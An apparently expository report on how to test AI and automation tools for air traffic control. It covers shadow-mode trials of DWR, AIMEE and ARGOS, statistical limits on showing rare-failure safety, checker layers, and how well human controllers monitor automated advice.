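The effect of delay became clear only when staff tried to use the routes. A coordinator who liked a suggestion printed it and carried it across the room to the dispatcher in charge of the flight. The dispatcher sent it to the crew, who asked the controller to approve it. Meanwhile the aircraft kept flying the old route, past the point where the shortcut should have begun. One user recorded a saving that shrank from 2.9 minutes to 1.2 by the time the controller approved the change. In another case the change came through within 36 seconds, and the flight kept nearly all of its 23-minute saving.

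To address these problems, NASA let users set a later starting point for the new route, so that the estimate included the time needed to arrange the change. It also began looking at a way to send routes directly to dispatchers' screens.

There was also an unexpected benefit. After requesting several individual reroutes, the airline's staff persuaded the FAA's national command centre to have a standing detour lifted. One of them estimated that this saved later flights 40 to 45 minutes, which estimates based on one flight at a time would not have included.

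### Savings that would have happened anyway

On one day of the trial, the dispatchers were working at another site, so nobody could request reroutes and DWR was effectively back in shadow mode. Four flights left Dallas/Fort Worth about 15 minutes apart on the same westbound detour. DWR suggested similar shortcuts for all four that would have saved 7 to 10 minutes each, and a coordinator accepted them.

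Air traffic control gave the third flight almost the same route as DWR had suggested, without the airline asking, and the flight saved 7.6 minutes. Its radar track showed no sign that the crew had to dodge the weather, which was good evidence that the suggestion was flyable. But one of the four savings would therefore have happened without DWR, and simply counting shadow suggestions would have attributed all four to the tool.

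NASA later compared days when the airline used DWR with days when it didn't. In a workshop talk also called *Dynamic Weather Routes*, McNally (2013) reported that the airline's flights saved 10% more on big storm days when staff were using the tool. This is a better measure of what DWR added, though storms differ and staff may have used the tool more when they expected it to help. Hiding the suggestions on randomly chosen days would have made the comparison fairer.

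The tool was built to route flights around storms, but longer use showed that most of its potential savings came from direct routes in clear weather. Borchers (2014) found this by analysing 752 flights for which the airline's coordinators accepted the tool's suggestions in 2013.

American Airlines saw a similar drop-off between suggestion and use in a later trial, not run in shadow mode, of routes that avoid forming contrails. The newsletter bluelines reports that dispatchers released the special plans for about 15% of more than 1,200 eligible flights, and that 112 flights flew them. Dispatchers' reasons for not releasing the plans included workload, turbulence and weather.

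A major airline tested DWR for three years, and NASA built a national version called NASCENT, according to a piece about DWR's developers, SAE's *Dave McNally, Aerospace Engineer, Air Traffic Management, and Kapil Sheth* (2016). It isn't clear whether any airline uses either tool today.

### Checking a fact and checking a decision

AIMEE reports when an aircraft's tail has left the runway strip, and its alert does not affect when that happens. Someone can watch the footage the next day and record how many seconds early or late the alert was, or that it never came. Every arrival therefore gives a usable measurement, without a simulator and without anyone acting on the alert. The team can group these measurements by weather, time of day and type of aircraft to see where the system is weak.

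The check needs reliable evidence of where the aircraft was. In thick fog, the reviewer may see no more than the cameras capture. Surface radar could provide the position instead, but it's a poor check on a system that uses radar itself, such as the version of AIMEE Min describes, which combines radar with video.

With DWR, the quantity of interest is a difference between two flying times:

$$S = t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}$$

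Here $S$ is the saving, $t_{\text{old}}$ the flying time on the existing route and $t_{\text{new}}$ the time on the suggested one. The aircraft can fly only one of the routes, so a model has to estimate $t_{\text{new}}$ in shadow mode and $t_{\text{old}}$ after a reroute. The 78 minutes "achieved" in 2012 are therefore partly a prediction, and moving from shadow mode to live use doesn't entirely solve the problem.

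This isn't too serious for flying time. McNally and colleagues used the same aircraft model for both routes, so most of the model's errors cancel, and they estimated the tool's average timing error at well below a minute. Researchers can also check afterwards whether a storm moved across a suggested route. These parts of a decision are predictions of fact, and shadow mode can test them almost as well as it tests AIMEE.

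Other people's responses are much harder to check. No recording can show whether a controller would have approved the route, how long approval would have taken, or which other aircraft would have had to move. Suggestions that look fine individually may also create too much traffic when combined. For example, the sector beyond a gap between storms may easily handle one flight that DWR routes through it, but not all the flights that arrive if dispatchers at 15 airlines accept the same shortcut.

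Divergence makes this difficulty more severe for an agent that separates aircraft. Even if reviewers agreed with nearly all of 40,000 shadow decisions by such an agent, those decisions would be far weaker evidence than AIMEE's 40,000 arrivals, because AIMEE's reviewers can check what happened, while the agent's reviewers could only give an opinion about what would have happened.

Even AIMEE's evidence covers only the alert, not what controllers would do with it. Rueckert estimates in *The Art of Intelligence in Digital Towers* that the system could add 20% to landing capacity on low-visibility days. A shadow trial can't confirm that, because controllers keep spacing arrivals as before. If they trusted AIMEE and reduced the gaps, the next aircraft would be nearer when each alert came. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 470 feet in two seconds, so a delay in the alert that was harmless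 in the trial might then force some arrivals to abandon their landing.

### ARGOS, a decision tool without published results

ARGOS is the closest of these systems to what Project Bluebird is trying to build. It is based at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls high-level traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system that would show controllers the available conflict-free solutions, recommend the best ones, and carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

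In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx says ARGOS's solutions must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 miles apart in one minute and 8 miles apart in eight minutes. The margin grows to allow for errors in prediction. At eight minutes it is 3 miles above the 5-mile minimum, which would cover an error of about 22 knots in the closing speed of two aircraft. ARGOS also tries to send flights directly to their exit point, let them climb early and descend late, and keep its solutions stable.

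ARGOS chooses its solutions by heuristics, but the plans include machine learning to predict how fast aircraft fly, climb and descend. Like AIMEE's outputs, these predictions concern matters of fact, so a shadow trial could check them against radar whenever the controller gave the clearance ARGOS had chosen. It could also test stability by counting how often small changes in the radar data make ARGOS change its solution. A shadow trial could only partly show whether the solutions are good, because that is a question about decisions rather than facts.

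The answer matters more under Maastricht's plan than it would for a tool like DWR. Hendrickx describes a choice between automating a little more of every task, which leads to a stage where controllers monitor a machine's decisions, and fully automating the simplest traffic first. Maastricht chose to start with the simplest traffic. The airline's staff in Texas decided whether to accept each of DWR's suggestions, but no controller would do this for the fully automated traffic, so bad solutions would have to be found before they reached an aircraft.

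Shadow mode can't test part of the design. ARGOS would send clearances to the cockpit as text, then compare them with data the aircraft sends back, such as the level the crew has selected. This comparison is meaningful only if the crew has received the clearance, and in shadow mode ARGOS doesn't send it.

Hendrickx shows a working prototype of ARGOS, version 2.19, but reports no shadow trial, traffic sample or error rate. According to Carvell and colleagues, ARGOS was still not in operation in January 2026.

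## How much traffic would be needed to show safety

Suppose AIMEE had never reported the runway clear too early in its 40,000 arrivals at Heathrow. (NATS has not published a count of these errors.) A system that made this mistake once in 20,000 arrivals would still have about a 14% chance of handling 40,000 without one. A clean record would therefore limit how high the error rate is likely to be, but wouldn't show that it is zero.

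### The rule of three

If an event happens at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is

$$P(0) = (1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting $e^{-\lambda n}$ to 0.05 gives

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

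Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 40,000 clean arrivals, the bound is about one error in 13,000.

Air traffic control has to meet a much stricter limit. EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) set a target level of safety, the highest acceptable accident rate from a given cause. Under this target, air traffic management may directly contribute to at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours of commercial aircraft. "Directly" means the accident wouldn't have happened without the failure in air traffic management. *Quantitative Safety Levels*, an article from the aviation safety site SKYbrary, still gave this figure in 2024 and says European states and providers use it to define their own targets.

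By the rule of three, showing that an agent meets the target would take 3 divided by 0.0000000155, or about 194 million flight hours without an accident. A sector that averages 15 aircraft around the clock has 15 × 8,760 = 131,400 flight hours a year, so one sector would need nearly 1,500 years. This estimate is optimistic, because the target covers all of air traffic management in a country or region. If a provider allowed the agent only a tenth of the target accident rate, the trial would take ten times as long.

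An agent with a true accident rate of a tenth of the target would still have a 26% chance of failing this test by having at least one accident in 194 million hours. After one accident, the trial would need about 306 million hours in total to support the same claim.

Less traffic is needed for more common events. To show that some less serious event happens less than once in 100,000 flight hours, the agent needs 300,000 flight hours without one. A single sector handles that much traffic in a little over two years.

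### Why two years would not be enough

The rule of three assumes that the hours are independent. In a real sector, one storm can affect a dozen aircraft, and a software fault that mishandles one diversion may mishandle them all. If a fault typically causes five events together, there are only a fifth as many clusters as events, so a trial is more likely to see none by luck. The trial then needs five times as many hours, which lengthens it from about two years to more than eleven.

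The rate also has to stay constant, but it may change with traffic. A sector with 15 aircraft has 105 pairs that could conflict, and one with 18 has 153. A 20% rise in traffic therefore creates 46% more pairs, so results from the first year may not apply to the last.

Software changes cause a bigger problem. Flight hours count only for the version of the agent that collected them, and Hawk's developers changed its rules between two exams seven months apart. If a new version arrived every six months, each would collect only 65,700 flight hours, so the best bound it could reach would be one event in about 22,000 hours, however many years the project lasted. A correction can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, which weakens any argument for carrying over some of the evidence on the grounds that each version is at least as good as the last.

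Finally, the rule assumes that researchers can observe the events, but in shadow mode they have to simulate them. If the simulator showed only half the losses the agent would have caused, the bound would double to $6/n$, and the two-year trial would take over four and a half years.

### Old results on rare failures

Butler and Finelli (1993) described the same problem for other safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in 10 million hours,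 and the European target is more than six times stricter than that threshold.

The paper also examines whether developers could show safety sooner by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell by a factor of more than 1,000 over the first six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults.

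Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian method, which starts with an observer's beliefs and updates them with the test results. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another $t$ hours without failure after $t_0$ clean hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

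After one clean year in a sector, the chance that the next year is also clean is therefore one in two, and the chance that the next ten are all clean is one in eleven. An observer can justify much stronger confidence only by starting with strong beliefs, and those beliefs need their own evidence.

Their data on a command and control system show that fixing faults brings diminishing returns. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers first find the faults that cause failures most often, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less.

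In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought the basic message still held, although cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. Project Bluebird's digital twin runs at about 50 times real time, so 1,000 computers could simulate 1,500 years of one sector's traffic in about 11 days if the agent kept up. The amount of traffic would no longer be the obstacle but, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, the simulator or the program that judges the results might be wrong. For example, if the twin got the slowest climbs wrong, it would repeat the error throughout the 1,500 years.

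### Starting from what is already known

Some evidence about an agent would exist before it was put on live traffic, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use that evidence without claiming too much for it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the assessor to say how likely every possible failure rate is, which few people could justify. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below some figure. Of all the sets of beliefs that fit this statement, the assessor then uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

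Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the result for self-driving software and list shadow-mode evaluation among its uses. If their formula for a record without failures is adapted to flight hours, the assessor's final confidence is at least

$$C = \frac{a\,e^{-\varepsilon n}}{a\,e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-a)\,e^{-bn}}$$

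Here $b$ is the highest acceptable failure rate for the agent, $\varepsilon$ is a stricter rate that the developers aimed for, and $a$ is the assessor's confidence, before the trial, that they achieved it. The formula assigns probability $a$ to a failure rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, the worst rate that would still count as success, and probability $1 - a$ to a rate just above $b$, where an unacceptable agent is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

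Suppose $b$ is the European target and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of it. The clean flight hours needed for 95% confidence depend heavily on $a$:

| Confidence before the trial | Clean flight hours needed | Time in one sector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 211 million | About 1,600 years |
| 90% | 54 million | About 400 years |
| 95% | None | None |

The length of trial needed depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief, and an assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no trial. For the event with a limit of one in 100,000 hours, 90% confidence cuts the trial from over two years to about eight months.

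It's hard to see what would justify 90% for an air traffic agent. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who relies on a development method's past record. After $n$ successes in $n$ similar projects, and with no other evidence, the expected chance that the next will succeed is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. No agent that decides clearances is in service, so $n$ is zero and the formula gives one half. Simulator results and exams could raise that figure, but Hawk and Falcon both failed their exams on safety.

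After a single failure, a system can need many more correct decisions to regain an assessor's confidence. Salako and Muhammad distinguish unnecessary interventions from missed dangers. In one of their examples, a system fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. It then needs roughly 10 billion more if the assessor ignores which kind of failure it was, but about 10 trillion if the assessor takes the kind into account. With weaker prior evidence, no number is enough, because the assessor's favourable belief may have rested entirely on the system never making that kind of mistake. A shadow log should therefore record whether the agent missed a conflict or acted on one that didn't exist.

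The same paper finds that if successive results may be related, confidence first rises as clean results accumulate, then falls, because a very long clean run starts to look like a spell of easy conditions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, address this by separating the chance that a test fails from the chance that it fails when the previous one did. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out the worst-case chance of running without failure in future, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. All of these methods still require knowing whether each shadow decision was right. Salako and Muhammad note that judging what would have happened requires a model, and they leave errors in those judgements out of their analysis.

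### Counting events that come before accidents

The most practical response is to count precursors, the less serious events that can lead to accidents, because they are common enough to measure. Hawk, for example, made seven safety faults in 90 minutes of exam traffic. If the faults were independent, the 95% range for the underlying rate would be about two to ten an hour. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that Hawk wasn't ready.

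To turn precursors into an accident rate, researchers have to assume how often a precursor leads to an accident. Suppose one loss of separation in 1,000 ends in an accident when controllers are in charge. At that ratio, an agent with one loss in 100,000 flight hours would cause one accident in 100 million hours, which is within the European target. But the ratio depends on how people recover from a loss. If the agent's losses came without warning, or if the controller had stopped paying close attention, one in 100 might end in an accident. The same number of losses would then produce an accident rate more than six times the target.

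EUROCONTROL's severity classes depend on recovery too. When two aircraft come closer than half the separation minimum, the event is a serious incident if nobody fully controls the situation, but a major incident if the crew or controller fully controls it and can recover. A shadow trial can estimate the distance but can't show whether anyone would have recovered. EUROCONTROL also set a numerical limit only for accidents and left states to work out limits for the lesser classes from their own records.

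Brooker (2007), in *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges*, explains why the conversion is easier for some parts of aviation than others. Analysts can estimate the risk from a few well-understood failures, such as aircraft drifting from their assigned height. Such estimates helped reduce the vertical separation between aircraft above 29,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000. But when the risk depends on how controllers and pilots respond to a problem, they can respond in too many ways for a model to predict accidents precisely. An agent's interactions with controllers and pilots are probably closer to this second case.

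### Looking for failures in a simulator

In stress testing, a program searches for situations in which the agent fails. It can vary climb rates, winds and pilot delays, keep the changes that bring aircraft closer together, and continue until the agent causes a loss of separation. An afternoon of testing could reveal a fault that would take decades to appear in a sector. But the number of failures found depends on how hard the program searched, so it doesn't give a failure rate. If the search finds nothing, the team can count that as evidence of safety only by assuming that the search covered the situations that matter. Littlewood and Strigini regarded stress testing of software mainly as a way to remove faults, and that seems right here too.

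Importance sampling can turn such a search into an estimate. Testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give each result less weight to compensate:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,I(x_i)$$

$N$ is the number of simulated encounters, $f(x_i)$ is the probability of encounter $x_i$ in real traffic, and $g(x_i)$ is its probability in the test. $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't.

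Suppose a slow climb and a late pilot response coincide in one encounter in a million. The testers make them coincide in one simulated encounter in 100, so each such case gets a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 simulated encounters, they see about 100 such cases, and the agent fails in 20. The estimated failure rate is 20 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in 5 million encounters. With ordinary sampling, they would need 5 million encounters, on average, to see one failure.

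*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes this method for equipment that warns pilots of an imminent collision. If the probability of a near mid-air collision is one in a billion, ordinary simulation needs billions of encounters to estimate it. According to the review, neither importance sampling nor stress testing guarantees performance, because either may miss some scenarios.

The estimate depends on the assumed figure of one in a million. If slow climbs and late responses tend to occur together, and the true figure is one in 100,000, the agent is ten times as dangerous as estimated. The team would also have to estimate the frequency of conflicts from long closed-loop simulations, because the decisions of an agent that separates aircraft affect which conflicts develop. According to Brooker, the developers of TCAS, the collision warning system in airliners, tested it by varying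 real traffic events, for example by moving the aircraft closer together. This makes sense for TCAS because it acts only once controllers and pilots have let a conflict develop.

### Adding up sectors

Ten sectors like the one in the example would supply 1.3 million flight hours a year. They would reach 300,000 hours in about 12 weeks, and 194 million in about 150 years.

Adding the hours together is valid only if the agent is about equally safe in every sector, or if only the average matters. Suppose it never causes the event in nine sectors but causes it five times per 100,000 hours in the tenth, which has awkward crossing routes. The tenth sector contributes 30,000 hours in the 12 weeks, so there is a 22% chance that the combined record shows no events, even though the agent's rate in that sector is five times the limit. The team should therefore run longer trials in the hardest sectors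 and report each one separately. Sectors that run the same software can also share a fault, so a rare date or message format could affect all ten at once.

### A simpler layer to catch mistakes

Instead of proving that a complicated agent is safe, developers can add a simple program that checks every clearance and blocks unsafe ones. They may be able to prove mathematically how the checker behaves. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) gives a proof of this kind for aircraft that coordinate their own paths. The planner keeps the estimated distance between two aircraft above the minimum plus a buffer. The true distance can then fall to the minimum only if the error in their relative position exceeds the buffer, so

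$$P(\text{loss of separation}) \le P(\text{error} > \text{buffer})$$

With a 5-mile minimum and a 3-mile buffer, the checker would require a predicted distance of more than 8 miles between aircraft. If fewer than one prediction in a million is wrong by more than 3 miles, then fewer than one in a million will be followed by a loss of horizontal separation.

This replaces a question about the agent's decisions with a question about prediction errors, which researchers can measure from radar. By the rule of three, they would need 3 million independent predictions with no error above 3 miles. Project Bluebird's archive of past flights is large enough for this, at least for ordinary traffic. The proof also requires that a path with the full buffer always exists, which may not be true in a crowded sector. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and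 its surroundings. If pilots follow every clearance in that description, the proof doesn't cover a crew that mishears one.

Even less testing would be needed if the agent's and the checker's failure rates could be multiplied. If the agent gives one dangerous clearance every 10,000 flight hours and the checker misses one in 10,000 of those clearances, one would get through every 100 million flight hours. Testers could check each rate with about 30,000 failure-free trials. But in one sector's live traffic, the agent would give only about 13 dangerous clearances a year, so most of the checker's trials would have to use simulated ones.

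Multiplying the rates assumes that the two programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. An agent and a checker that both receive the same false radar position could easily fail together too. In the worst case, the checker would miss every one of the agent's mistakes, and the rate would go back to one in 10,000 hours.

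Defences in aviation have failed together before. In the 2002 Überlingen collision, Brooker notes, the controller's conflict alert wasn't working properly and the telephone network was completely out of order. Giving the checker its own source of data would make it more plausible that the two programs fail independently, but the team would still need to test them together.

### Comparing the agent with controllers

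A provider may care less about an absolute rate than about whether the agent is worse than its controllers. Suppose both handle the same amount of traffic and the agent causes twice as many losses of separation. On average, two thirds of all the losses will then be the agent's, instead of half. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the two are equally safe, the team needs a total number of losses of about

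$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.645 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.842\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3}}}{\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{2}}\right)^2 \approx 54$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. Typically, the agent would have 36 of the losses and the controllers 18. An exact calculation gives a few more than 54 losses.

If controllers have one such event in 100,000 flight hours and the agent has two, 54 events take 1.8 million hours of traffic. The table shows how long one sector would need for this and for events of other frequencies, with the time for a clean record alongside:

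| How often controllers have the event | Time to show the agent's rate is no higher, if it has no events | Time to detect that the agent's rate is double |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 flight hours | 20 hours | 5 days |
| Once in 10,000 flight hours | 12 weeks | 1.4 years |
| Once in 100,000 flight hours | 2.3 years | 14 years |
| Once in 65 million flight hours (the European accident target) | About 1,500 years | About 8,800 years |

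The team can shorten the comparison by using past records of controllers' losses. If those records are long enough to treat the controllers' rate as known, the trial needs only enough traffic to expect eight losses at that rate. An agent with twice that rate would have about 16. For the event that occurs once in 100,000 hours, this shortens the trial from 14 years to about six. But if the twin missed half the agent's losses, an agent with double the controllers' rate would look as safe as the controllers.

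## Controllers' workload and their ability to catch errors

The tests described so far measure what an agent does by itself. In advisory use, safety would also depend on how many of the agent's bad clearances the controller caught. Passive shadow mode gives no direct evidence about this, because the working controller never sees the agent's output and so can't trust, doubt or overrule it. It also leaves the controller's workload unchanged.

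The trial log allows a rough estimate of the extra work. If the agent would have shown 40 suggestions during a sector's busiest ten minutes, and each takes five seconds to check, checking them would take 200 of the 600 seconds. Some of this would replace thinking that the controller does now, but perhaps not much. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the official summary of a European project called MAHALO, points out that a controller with an advisory tool has to process the advice and compare it with their own plan, and that earlier research found such tools could increase task load.

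### People in the trial

Active shadow mode comes closer to real supervision, because an off-duty controller at the trial position can respond to the agent's output. A trial of this kind needs at least four people:

| Person | What they see | What they do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working controller | The normal display | Runs the traffic | The trial distracts them |
| Off-duty controller | Live traffic and the agent's output | Accepts, changes or rejects each clearance | They judge under easier conditions than the real job |
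| Safety observer | The control room and the trial | Stops the trial if it disturbs the operation | They get absorbed in the agent's performance |
| Engineer | Data feeds, delays and faults | Keeps the system running and labels faults | They fix something halfway through and change the test |

The safety observer shouldn't also grade the agent, since someone writing comments on a clearance isn't watching the control room.

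The off-duty controller does not have to talk to pilots or answer the telephone, and nobody gets hurt if they miss something. Rejecting a clearance does not affect the traffic, so they never have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. Their workload ratings will therefore probably be lower than a real supervisor's. They may also have a shift to work afterwards, so trial sessions should count as working time on the roster.

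Even when the trial display is hidden from the working controller, questionnaires, eye-tracking equipment and visitors standing behind the desk can distract them from the traffic, so interviews should wait until the controller has handed over the sector. A controller who knows that researchers are watching may also work more carefully than usual, which would make the agent look worse by comparison.

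The log records each controller's clearances next to the agent's, so a manager could use it to rank staff by how often they disagree with the agent or how much extra distance their aircraft fly. This would be unfair, because controllers act on telephone calls and pilot requests that the agent never receives. It could also be dangerous, since a controller who expects to compare badly on efficiency may be tempted to let BAW123 climb straight through AEU666's level instead of stopping it below.

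Removing names from the log doesn't make controllers anonymous, because the roster shows who was working the sector when each entry was made. The provider could keep the roster separate from the log by giving it to someone outside management. It should also agree with staff in advance who may read the log, for what purpose, and what happens if it reveals a serious error. Aviation's usual principle, called just culture, protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are grossly negligent. This consultation is easier before a trial than after it, and SMART, the US planning tool, has already led to a dispute over how far controllers were involved.

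### Measuring workload and awareness

Researchers often measure workload with a questionnaire called NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they did. In the full version, they also go through the 15 possible pairs of items and say which of each pair contributed more to their workload. The score is

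$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating for item $i$ and $w_i$ is the number of times the person chose it. For example, a controller might rate mental demand at 80 (chosen five times), time pressure at 70 (four), effort at 60 (three), poor performance at 30 (two), frustration at 20 (once) and physical demand at 10 (never). The score would be 63.

A single workload score for a half-hour run can't show that the controller was overloaded for two minutes in the middle. A low score isn't always good either, since a bored supervisor may report a low workload while noticing very little.

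To measure awareness, researchers can stop a simulator, blank the screen and ask questions such as "What level is AEU666 at?" They can't do this to a working controller, but they can do it at the trial position in active shadow mode, because blanking that screen affects no aircraft. The answers need careful interpretation, since controllers may not memorise numbers that they can read on the radar label. In one experiment described below, controllers recalled only about 17% of aircraft altitudes even when they were in charge of the traffic. A less disruptive method is to leave the screen on and time the answer, but the question may draw attention to an aircraft that the controller had forgotten.

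Eye tracking shows where a controller looks and for how long, but not what they understand. A controller can look straight at two converging aircraft without realising that they will conflict. Counting clearances is easy and needs no extra equipment, but it leaves out most of a supervisor's work, which is silent. Some projects also record brain activity and skin conductance as signs of workload or stress. These measurements change from second to second, but researchers have to work out whether the traffic, the tool or something unrelated caused a change.

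None of these methods shows whether a controller catches errors. To find out, the team has to include some bad clearances and count how many the controller rejects. It also has to count the good clearances that the controller rejects, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Signal detection theory combines the two:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of bad clearances rejected and $F$ is the share of good ones rejected. The function $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose two controllers both reject 90% of bad clearances, but one rejects 10% of good ones and the other rejects 50%. The first scores about 2.6 and the second about 1.3, because the first is much better at telling good clearances from bad ones.

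A rejection doesn't prove that the controller disliked the solution. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, examined why controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions when they mistakenly believed a machine had produced them.

### How supervision weakens

A controller watching an AI agent issue clearances may check every one for the first hour and find nothing wrong. Checking then begins to feel pointless, so the controller looks less often or less carefully. Researchers call this complacency or over-reliance, but it isn't just laziness, because nearly every check is wasted effort if the agent is right 999 times in 1,000.

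Making decisions also helps controllers keep a mental picture of the traffic. A controller who has just stopped BAW123's climb at flight level 290 knows why it is there and that it still needs to climb. A supervisor who watched the agent do it may know neither, and would have to work both out before taking over. Over months, the supervisor's skill may also fade, particularly for difficult conflicts, which they would rarely have solved even before the agent was introduced.

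Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues review these problems in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (2026). They add that the problems are worse when it is unclear who is responsible for a task, or when the design gives people little help in taking over. Some can appear within an hour at a trial position, but fading skill can't appear in a shadow trial, however long it lasts, because the working controllers still handle all the traffic and so lose no practice.

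### Controllers as monitors

In 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman tested passive monitoring in a simulator study of Free Flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and keep themselves apart. According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), an online summary of the experiment, each controller worked with moderate traffic, averaging 11 aircraft, and heavy traffic, averaging 17. At each level, they spent one session detecting and resolving conflicts and another monitoring the traffic and clicking a button when they saw a conflict. The researchers rotated the sector and changed the call signs so that they could use the same problems in both roles without obvious repetition.

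On average, controllers flagged a conflict 251 seconds in advance when they were in control and 197 seconds in advance when they were monitoring. The difference came from heavy traffic, where monitors were almost two minutes slower. In that time, two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would get about 31 miles closer. In moderate traffic, monitors were no slower than controllers who were in control.

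Heavy traffic raised the share of conflicts that controllers missed from 15% to 65%, but monitoring didn't significantly increase it. NASA-TLX workload scores also rose with traffic. They didn't differ significantly between controllers who were monitoring and those in charge, perhaps because those in charge had the extra work of resolving conflicts. Workload ratings alone would therefore not have revealed the two-minute delay.

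The experiment was small, with 14 controllers according to the summary and 18 according to other accounts. The controllers weren't used to pilots choosing their own routes, which may explain why they missed so many conflicts, and practice might have helped. They were also monitoring pilots' decisions rather than a machine's. Still, controllers supervising an AI agent would be in a similar position, watching traffic they don't control, and the delay was longest in heavy traffic, where providers would most like help.

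Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a tool that detected conflicts. When the tool worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they had no tool. So controllers can perform worse with a tool than without one, even when they are free to ignore it.

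Something similar may happen with tools already in service. *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) examined losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that occurred although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. Its eye-tracking study suggests that the more time controllers spend examining the conflicts the tool presents, the less they spend searching for others. If so, even a tool that raises only correct alerts can make controllers slower to find a conflict it leaves out.

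### MAHALO and advice in the controller's own style

Recent European projects have mostly studied what makes controllers accept advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues describe MAHALO's main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and the researchers analysed results from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an agent that handled routine tasks and proposed a turn for each conflict. They could accept or change the turn, and in Sweden they could also reject it.

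One version of the advice matched the controller's own style, one matched the group's, and a third came from a reinforcement learning model that searched for an optimal solution without using either style. The display showed the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe headings and speeds, or both with a written explanation.

The researchers measured how far controllers changed the separation that the agent had aimed for. For the conflict in which the aircraft crossed at 68 degrees, the average changes were:

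| Country | Personal advice | Group advice | Optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 nautical miles | 1.52 nautical miles | 0.54 nautical miles |
| Sweden | 0.70 nautical miles | 1.45 nautical miles | 2.02 nautical miles |

Controllers in Italy followed the optimised advice most closely, while those in Sweden stayed closest to the personal advice. The most likely reason is that the optimised advice differed greatly between the two countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for 6.6 miles of separation, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for 10.7. Controllers whose usual margins were close to the machine's tended to respond better to its advice.

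The personal advice was also only loosely tailored to each controller. The researchers had too few examples to train a reliable model for each one, so they based the advice on patterns in six attempts at each conflict. A few controllers solved it the same way every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, or how much space they left. An agent in a shadow trial therefore can't be expected to match controllers' decisions more often than controllers repeat their own.

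More detailed displays had no overall effect on controllers' responses and, if anything, made those responses less favourable. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra detail let controllers see when the agent's margin differed from the one they preferred. This is a good reason not to judge an explanation by whether controllers accept the advice, since a clear explanation of bad advice should make them reject it. Workload differed significantly between types of advice in only one of the four combinations of country and conflict, and that difference was barely significant, so it may well be due to chance.

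MAHALO is better evidence about controllers' preferences than about their ability to catch errors. Every run contained one scripted conflict, which the agent detected, so controllers never had to find one that it had missed. They also did no radio work, and the simulator paused for ratings after each response.

### TAPAS and explanations

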